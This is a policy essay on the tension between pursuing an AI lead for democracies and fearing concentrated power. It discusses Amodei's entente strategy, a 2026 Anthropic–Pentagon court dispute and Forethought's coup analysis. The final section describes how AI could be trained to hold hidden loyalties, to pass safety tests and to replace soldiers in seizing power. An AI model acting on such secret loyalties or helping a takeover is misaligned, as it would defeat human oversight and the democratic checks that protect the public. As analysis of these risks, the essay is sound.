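# Seeking an AI Lead for Democracies While Warning Against Concentrated Power: The Defenses and How They Hold Up

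## The position, the charge of inconsistency and the three replies

Several leaders of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI systems, warn that advanced AI could put a dangerous amount of power in very few hands. They also urge the United States and its allies to get well ahead of China in building it. These two views seem to conflict. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set out both in essays, so his version is the easiest to examine.

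Critics say it is inconsistent to seek an AI lead for democracies while warning against concentrated power. Defenders have three replies: democracies restrain their rulers in ways that dictatorships do not, a world of evenly matched AI powers might be less stable than one with a clear leader, and a lead held by a group of states differs from control by a single company.

Amodei is an interested party, because keeping advanced chips away from Chinese rivals would help Anthropic whether or not it helped democracy. When he published his warnings in January 2026, The Decoder reported that some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. His arguments could still be right, but they need support from people with less to gain.

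### The case for a lead

Both views concern "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each acting perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away, though it could also be much further off.

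In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote mostly about the benefits powerful AI could bring. He expected it to improve health and reduce poverty almost as a matter of course, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to advance peace and democracy. AI helps whoever uses it, and it is likely to be good at propaganda and surveillance, which are what autocrats most need. So he wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, partly to avoid defeat and partly to curb abuses inside authoritarian countries.

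His plan for getting there is the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies secures its own supply chain, builds bigger systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to the main inputs. The most important input is compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI. The main tool for blocking it is export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries. The coalition then uses its advantage to build military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that backs its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the holdouts grow isolated, until they would do better to take the deal than to face a stronger opponent. The lead might be temporary at first,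 but Amodei hopes democracies could make it last, in what he calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell.

He took the name from a paper then forthcoming at RAND, the American policy research institute, but RAND has no single view on the matter. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, recommends preparing to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and says explicitly that it is not a plan for winning the race.

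*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, added a second use for the lead. He argued that without chips, autocracies would fall a few years behind, giving democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully without losing first place. He doubts the controls could delay autocracies by more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips. He has kept this position since. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he called for mandatory safety testing along with tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply.

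### The warning

The same January essay has a long section on how people might use AI to seize power. Amodei's central argument is that a dictator today needs other people to carry out orders, and many people will refuse to do certain things. Powerful AI could remove that limit by doing the work of the soldiers, censors and informers. Amodei lists four tools that worry him: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance that could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, propaganda that adapts to one person over years, and strategic advice from AI that is good enough to coordinate the other three.

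He then ranks the actors he fears, the most worrying first:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China comes second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state under an autocratic government.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centers. They mostly build no frontier models of their own, but they could seize the facilities on their soil and run somebody else's.
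4. AI companies, which have the models, the data centers, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

The entry for democracies is surprising because Amodei wants to arm these countries. He compares them to an immune system because the world needs them to fight off autocracies, but they may also turn on the body they protect. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the army against civilians. But AI tools need so few operators, Amodei writes, that a government might get around these protections, and some democracies are already letting them erode. Political scientists call the gradual weakening of such limits by elected leaders democratic backsliding. The 2024 entente passage has no comparable warning about the coalition itself, so his position had changed.

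His answer is that democracies may use AI to defend themselves however they see fit, as long as doing so does not make them "more like our autocratic adversaries." Under this rule, they may not use it for mass propaganda or mass surveillance of their own citizens. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate defensive uses, so he asks for guardrails on those, possibly including oversight from branches of government other than the executive. His greatest fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button," so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's help.

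He also gives an example of how the law might fail. Recording every conversation on every street corner would probably not violate the US Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sifted the recordings, but AI could transcribe all of them and work out which citizens are loyal. Amodei therefore supports new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. That is sensible, but if existing law does not already forbid what the rule forbids, the rule depends for now on the goodwill of the governments it is supposed to restrain.

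### Others who hold both views

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, put the case for a lead more starkly in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed. Its opening, which appears in AllSides' *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), describes one future in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and another in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench themselves, and says "there is no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he wanted better security, far more data centers and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new models for setting global norms. Just before the op-ed appeared, he told Axios that the democratic world, with a small "d", needed to win (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). In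 Ma's account, he describes abuses of power only by authoritarian regimes.

The other half came later, in company statements. When OpenAI (2025) launched a program to help foreign governments build data centers, it defined "democratic AI" to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control. In the same announcement, it described close partnership with the US government as the best way to spread democratic AI and asked partner countries to invest in continued American leadership. In April 2026, OpenAI went further in *Our principles*, stating that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralized way, and pledging to work for the latter. OpenAI (2026) repeated the pledge in its June policy agenda.

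"Decentralized" has a narrow meaning here, though. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* points out that Altman means access for users and does not offer competing providers as an alternative. A world in which everyone uses OpenAI's models would therefore count as decentralized.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has the most hawkish version. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is about superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the effect of a lead to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence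 could produce an equally one-sided result. He also warns that a dictator with superintelligence could have a robotic army and police that never disobey, and so would never face a coup or an uprising. Aschenbrenner says he favors democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

### The charge of inconsistency

In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark made an early and forceful attack on the entente strategy, calling it a "suicide race". He argued that if the West races, China will too, both will cut corners on safety, and whoever finishes first will lose control of what they have built. He would rather both sides set national safety standards and hold back any system that nobody knows how to control.

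If Tegmark is right about control, nobody will have a lead worth arguing over. But his objection would apply just as well to a race between two saints. The charge of inconsistency grants that AI will do what its owners tell it, and worries about the owners. It goes like this:

1. Concentrated AI power is dangerous, whoever holds it.
2. A decisive lead in AI is concentrated AI power.
3. So seeking a decisive lead in AI is dangerous, even when democracies do it.

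Amodei's own writing supplies much of the evidence for both premises. He counts democracies among the threats, and he writes that if one country's military controlled the geniuses in the data center and nobody else had anything similar, a war with it would be like a war between humans and mice. That is hard to call anything but concentrated power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough to allow complete domination of the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) notes that advocates of racing tend to avoid the term, and that Amodei's phrase is "robust military superiority".

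The 2024 plan makes it difficult for a defender to argue that the entente needs only a modest lead. The plan works by getting adversaries to give up competing, and a rival who expects to catch up next year has little reason to do that.

That conclusion does not show that seeking a lead is wrong, because a dangerous course can still be the right one, as surgery often is. Amodei largely accepts the conclusion. He writes that the tools needed to fight autocracies could, if taken too far, create tyranny at home. He can recommend a course he calls dangerous without contradicting himself, provided he thinks the alternatives are worse. The charge of strict inconsistency therefore fails against him, but he can still be charged with making a bad bet, and whether he has done so depends mostly on facts. Not everyone in the industry accepts the bet. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued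 in July 2026 for giving very capable AI to as many people as possible, as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments.

### The three replies, and what would have to be true

**Internal checks.** The most direct reply is that it matters who holds the power. Democracies have internal checks: courts, legislatures, elections, a free press, and officials who can refuse an order. Aschenbrenner makes the case well in another chapter, *The Project*, which predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence. He observes that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that laws, courts and habits that have lasted for hundreds of years prevent this, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. The country relies on these same checks to control its nuclear arsenal, rather than giving private companies arsenals of their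 own.

But several of these checks work because rulers need other people. On Amodei's account, AI would remove that dependence, and it would do so in Washington as well as in Beijing. A drone swarm built to obey will carry out an illegal order that a general could refuse. Secrecy is also a problem. Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials this time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also argues for a national effort, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and calls for something like the nuclear chain of command.

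So the reply holds if the checks bind whoever actually controls the AI and take effect as fast as the AI can be used. A court with full authority over a program is little help if it rules a year after the damage, and a legislature cannot restrain a system it does not know exists.

**An unstable balance.** Another reply is that the alternative to a clear lead is a multipolar world, in which several rival powers have AI of similar strength, and that this would be worse. Someone who gives this reply can accept both premises but question the charge's unstated assumption that there is a safer option.

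Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-year lead, the democracies could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure their systems were safe, but that with a two-month lead they would not dare. Another part of the argument is that an AI treaty would be harder to keep than a nuclear one. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated would have gained very little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, both sides would know that cheating could gain them everything. Amodei adds that a balance of power might not last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a small lead could keep widening. He wants to be sure that no autocracy gets such a lead first. If the balance did last, it could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, each holding down its own people, as in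 Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

These are good reasons to fear a close race, but less clearly reasons to try to win one, because trying may provoke rivals. Tegmark expects it to make China race harder. Aschenbrenner himself concedes, again in a footnote, that rivals would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centers before its lead became permanent. If leads do keep growing, the most dangerous time may be just before one becomes permanent, and the entente strategy is meant to bring democracies to that point.

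This reply holds only if a large lead is attainable, pursuing one is safer than pursuing a balance, and the leader uses it for caution rather than to go even faster. Anthropic again contrasted a long lead with a close race in a May 2026 paper, which gives one scenario for each. Even if all three conditions are met, the reply shows only that somebody should lead. A defender still needs one of the other replies to show that it should be the democracies.

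**A bloc of states.** The remaining reply is that a decisive lead need not concentrate power. In a bloc advantage, a group of allied states holds the AI lead, which leaves power in many hands. Aschenbrenner thinks it absurd that a chief executive should hold the equivalent of the nuclear button, and expects allies to provide "helpful checks and balances" on one another. His model is the Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent.

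The claim that states are safer holders of AI than companies is mixed here with the claim that several holders are safer than one. Amodei's ranking fits badly with the first claim, since he puts democracies above AI companies as a threat. He ranks companies lower because they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what an AI dictatorship would need is illegal for them to build. But the legitimacy that makes a government more answerable than a company also lets the government do things that a company would be taken to court for.

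The claim about numbers depends on what the allies control. In a 2025 paper on security, OpenAI said it aimed to build a broad coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" while keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* objects that every partnership in OpenAI's program for foreign governments needs Washington's approval. Under such an arrangement, one government makes the decisions however many countries join. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell “Democratic AI”*, asks whether tying the project to the US government serves democracy at all when, in his view, American democracy is faltering and President Trump is driving close allies away.

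The reply therefore holds if power inside the bloc is divided among several parties that can refuse one another. An ally that rents its AI from American companies can complain but has little to withhold. Japan and South Korea are better placed, because the coalition Aschenbrenner imagines would need their part of the chip supply chain.

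## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon: democratic checks under pressure

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The dispute is a real test of the reply about internal checks, because an American administration wanted fewer limits on its use of AI and other people tried to stop it. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts at length in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

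### From contract to blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time nobody at the Department seemed to object to these limits. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in force.

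In fall 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, kept trading drafts by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

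Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other Department suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Department shut out a supplier that might sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

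At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The only analysis behind the designation is a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, after Hegseth's announcement. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

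### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The case before Lin challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and a designation under a 2010 law on defense purchasing. The case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, challenged a parallel designation under a 2018 law on government supply chains.

The early rulings had opposite results. On March 26, 27 days after Trump's order, Lin suspended the measures before her until she could decide the case, which a judge may do only for a plaintiff who is likely to win. Her order left the Department free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the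 judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of the Department's choice of AI during an active military conflict.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
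|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, under the law at issue | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Whether Anthropic qualified | No: it refused openly, and officials had no basis for expecting sabotage | Yes: it builds limits into Claude that have blocked tasks for government users |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Department acted on the refusal of a contract term, not on Anthropic's opinions |
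| Fair process | Anthropic got no notice or hearing beforehand | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the 2010-law designation unlawful | The 2018-law designation stands |

The judges disagreed partly because the laws differ, but they also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude had refused government work. The one Lin mentions repeatedly happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The D.C. Circuit also cited a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use when talking to a contractor, and Amodei then assured the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

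Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. I find these claims hard to reconcile with an official's belief that a new contract was very close, and Lin has the stronger argument on the facts.

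The D.C. Circuit makes a better, more modest point that nobody can fully predict what a model trained to refuse some requests will do, and that the Department may prefer not to take the chance. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If unpredictability and a few built-in refusals are enough, a secretary could use the 2018 law against almost any AI supplier he fell out with. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had told the lawyers in May that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness",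 as Law & Crime reported.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three rulings that favored the executive. So as of early December the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott.

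### What each check did

Anthropic's refusal took effect immediately, and the Department never won the right to use Claude for either purpose. But the protection was fragile. The limits on military use were purely contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Department was using Claude. Anthropic might never have known if officials had broken the terms. Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone, so a company with fewer other customers might have signed.

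Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The Pentagon therefore had a willing supplier by the end of the day. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was hardly a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

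Competition between AI companies keeps any one of them from holding too much power, but it also made it easy for the Pentagon to get around Anthropic's refusal. A joint refusal by the leading developers would have been much harder to ignore. Some employees at OpenAI and Google seem to have agreed, since they filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The courts took longer. In the 27 days before Lin's first order, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to stop using Claude, some within hours. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's order, and the D.C. Circuit ruled nearly a month later.

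Her rulings changed what the government could do to Anthropic but not how it could use AI, because neither lawsuit was about whether the military may conduct mass surveillance or deploy fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was defending its right to refuse those uses without being punished. Even if it had won completely, the Department could still have done both with another company's model, as far as the law allowed.

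The 2010 law gave officials inside the government a formal chance to slow things down. It requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, decide that no milder measure would work, and explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered. The Department's own rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without the required explanation, and Congress did not ask for it.

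Congress still influenced the dispute through laws it had passed years earlier. Lin found the designation illegal partly because of the missing explanation. But the broader wording of the 2018 law gave Hegseth the power that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

Speaking out probably brought on Anthropic's punishment, but it also gave the company a stronger case than a quiet refusal would have. News reports in January and February made the Department's demand a public issue, and Lin found no sign that officials had called Anthropic a supply chain risk before then. In his memo, Michael even counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The company's free speech claim came from its public statements, and the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth became some of the best evidence for it.

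Outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit came from a wide range of groups, including 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians, but they did not persuade the majority. Only one outside brief supported the Department.

### The gap in surveillance law

A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would not rule out mass surveillance, because the law bans less of it than most people would expect.

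The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and officials generally need a warrant to search a house or tap a phone. But this protection covers only what courts count as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, that has mostly meant an intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. People have little expectation of privacy in what they do in front of others, so a police officer can watch a street and usually film it. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people also give up protection for much of what they share with a business, including bank records and the phone numbers they dial.

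*Carpenter v. United States* narrowed that rule in 2018. Investigators had compelled a suspect's phone company to hand over 127 days of location records, and the Court held that they needed a warrant because such records reveal so much about a person's life. But government agencies can get similar data without compelling anyone, because phone apps collect it and brokers sell it to anyone who will pay. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but it did not pass the Senate.

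The law treats recordings made in public similarly, although some judges have begun to treat them differently when they accumulate. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's program of photographing most of the city from the air, because the police could use the pictures to reconstruct people's movements over weeks. Courts might eventually apply that reasoning to purchased data and networks of street cameras, but it was far from a general rule when Anthropic and the Department were negotiating.

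As with Amodei's street-corner recordings, the amount of work involved used to protect people where the law did not. A purchased location file usually has no names in it, but an analyst can identify a phone's owner from where it spends the night, then see which clinic, church or political meeting the owner visits. If this takes an hour per person, doing it for 340 million Americans would keep 170,000 analysts busy for a year, so an agency would do it only for a few suspects. AI could do it for everyone, add shopping records, social media posts and camera footage, and pick out whichever people an official asked about. The combined profile can reveal things a person never told anyone, even though no single record is more public than before.

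The Department has internal rules on what its intelligence staff may collect about Americans, but the executive branch made those rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic's contract term would therefore have prohibited some things that the law arguably allowed. Lin did not find that the Department was planning mass surveillance, and officials may simply have disliked a supplier setting terms. But later officials with other plans could also use a clause that allowed every lawful use.

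### Who should set the limits

The government has a serious argument. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and they can remove him, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. No commander should have to call a software company in the middle of an attack, yet Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits.

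Any rule that lets a company limit how the military uses its technology has to work for all suppliers, including those whose objections are less sympathetic than Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance. If a supplier thought it wrong to defend Taiwan and wrote that into its terms, many of Anthropic's supporters would want elected officials to make the final decision. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but the military cannot depend on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

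Most of that is compatible with what Anthropic did. A supplier that declines to sell does not command the army, which can buy from someone else. Amodei publicly accepted that the Department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the Department could choose any vendor. If it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable, its obvious remedy was to end the contract.

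The argument does not justify the punishment. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's boycott covered private business unrelated to defense. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the boycott. Using the Defense Production Act would have gone further, because Anthropic could no longer have declined.

The one weakness in Anthropic's position is that a supplier that is hard to replace can make demands an ordinary seller could not. Contractors had built Claude into products the military uses, and Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months for removing it. The Department can reduce that leverage by keeping several suppliers, but doing so takes time.

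The appeal to elected officials also leaves out Congress, whose members are elected too and could decide by statute whether the military may buy Americans' location data or let a machine choose whom to kill. Where Congress has not acted, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves those choices to the executive branch. Anyone who thinks a company's chief executive should not make them has a good reason to want Congress to pass a law.

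### The comparison with China

Chinese law gives a company much less room to refuse. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies can face consequences even for ignoring official advice. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York although, according to The Wall Street Journal, Chinese regulators had suggested that it wait. Within days the regulators opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The following year Didi left the New York exchange and publicly accepted the regulators' fine of about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws.

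Didi's case did not involve weapons or spying, so the parallel is loose, but Anthropic had far more ways to respond. It sued, won in one court, and by April was discussing new work with the White House. Foreign companies can also sue in American courts. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had denied fair process to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, when it listed Hesai as a Chinese military company. The judges left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, but it is hard to imagine an American defense supplier winning a similar ruling from a Chinese court.

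Defenders of the entente strategy are therefore right that American institutions give a company ways to resist the government that Chinese companies rarely have. But their reply also requires checks on how a government uses AI, and in this case the checks mostly restrained how a government treated a supplier. The only limit that went beyond existing law was a contract clause that Anthropic could not enforce. The Department had another company under contract the same day, while the courts took nearly four weeks to give Anthropic any relief, and the rest of the dispute was still in court nine months later.

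## AI-enabled coups: how the checks could be bypassed

The checks in the Pentagon dispute all depended on people who were free to say no. A chief executive refused a contract term, judges ruled against a president, and retired officers signed a brief. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what could happen to a democracy once its leaders no longer need such people. It makes the strongest case against relying on internal checks because it accepts that they have mostly worked so far and explains how AI could stop them working.

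In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or a single person seizes power by using AI to do what once needed many willing people. The April 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" considers AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed at the time, but the paper treats its arrival within five or ten years as a serious possibility.

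### Three ways to do without people

The simplest way for a leader to bypass the checks is to have AI workers that obey nobody else. Armies and ministries will replace some soldiers and civil servants with AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival. Somebody then has to decide whose orders the AI follows. The leader has a legitimate claim to obedience and an obvious interest in asserting it, and in an emergency few people will want to cause delays by arguing. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since many people will want it to follow the law as well. But a leader risks little by asking for loyalty, because he or she can do so openly.

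Hidden loyalty is harder to arrange, and company executives are in the best position to do it. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI. The executive tells this AI to train the next model to be secretly loyal to the executive and to pass every safety test. The new model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on. A few generations later, the army buys drones whose software comes from one of these models. Auditors might miss the loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the company's, or because the company has not let them examine the training data. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

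In 2025 the main protection was that planting a sophisticated secret loyalty in an AI model took a lot of skilled work, and so involved many people who might talk. That protection is weakening as models take on more of the work. They were already writing most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for new limits on how governments use AI.

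A few people could also keep the strongest AI to themselves. Rising costs might leave only one or two leading developers, and a government might merge those into a single project. Inside the project, rules meant to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists would also keep them from most employees, while a chief executive or president could demand an exemption. Someone with sole use of the system could look for loopholes in the constitution, hack the army's robots, or design weapons for an automated factory with no workers to raise the alarm. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests they could simply ask the AI how to get systems loyal to them installed in the government and the army.

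Davidson also says that a plotter would not need the whole army. *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that it already has. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so plotters take the radio station and announce victory to discourage resistance. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if a tenth of an army's AI secretly served the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A careful engineer might design military AI to do nothing when in doubt, which could help the plotter.

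### A robot army with no rule for conflicting orders

One of Forethought's scenarios begins with a military that faces a dangerous rival and buys robots to replace its soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. The scenario stops at the point where the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP how he thinks a similar story would unfold in the United States. Together the two accounts go roughly like this:

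1. Tension with the rival rises, and the military wants its robots quickly. Congress could withhold the money until somebody writes clear rules of command, but delay looks dangerous and a coup sounds far-fetched, so it pays.
2. The president argues that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics warn publicly that this makes a coup possible. The president has loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents, so the critics lose, and so do any officials who wanted to put the law first.
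3. The robots replace the soldiers. The most important human check, a soldier's ability to refuse an illegal order, disappears here, perhaps years before anyone gives one.
4. The president starts to ignore legal limits, and a court rules against him. Judges have no troops of their own. They depend on officials to carry out a ruling, and ultimately on an army that would not help a president defy it. The robots now have an order and a law that forbids it, and some of them follow the order.
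5. Crowds gather in the capital, and the president sends drones to clear the streets. Davidson doubts that they would shoot many people, because a leader in this position wants to look legitimate. But protest can no longer work by making soldiers choose a side.
6. Officials who still refuse lose their jobs or go to jail, and AI does their work. Strikes fail for the same reason. An election might still take place, but nobody could make the loser leave.

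Congress, the press and the civil service have their best chance of stopping a coup in the first two steps, when it still looks like a detail of procurement. By step four, they can't stop it even if they are entirely in the right. If Singh is right, the president needs only enough obedient robots to convince everyone else that he has won, so the robots don't have to obey him every time.

Step two might even be legal. Davidson believes the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but its framers did not foresee a robot army, and he is not confident that the text prohibits one.

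### A limit that dictators and democracies share

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, gives Amodei's point about rulers and their human enforcers as a reason to fear a Chinese lead in AI.

The point is sound, but it applies equally to an American president. In the robot-army scenario, the president no longer needs soldiers, who might refuse an order, and so can ignore court rulings and election results.

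If an autocrat who replaces human enforcers with obedient AI might never lose power, there is more reason to want democracies ahead. But democracies were supposed to be safer holders of a lead because internal checks constrain their leaders, and obedient AI removes some of those checks.

Democracies have an advantage in that they can still set the robots' rules in public, where legislatures, courts and the press can object. Davidson told AXRP that the leaders of countries like China and Russia have already completed half or more of the steps in such a takeover. A defender can therefore argue that democracies have a better chance of building new checks before the old ones fail. This is weaker than claiming that their present checks make it safe to give them decisive power.

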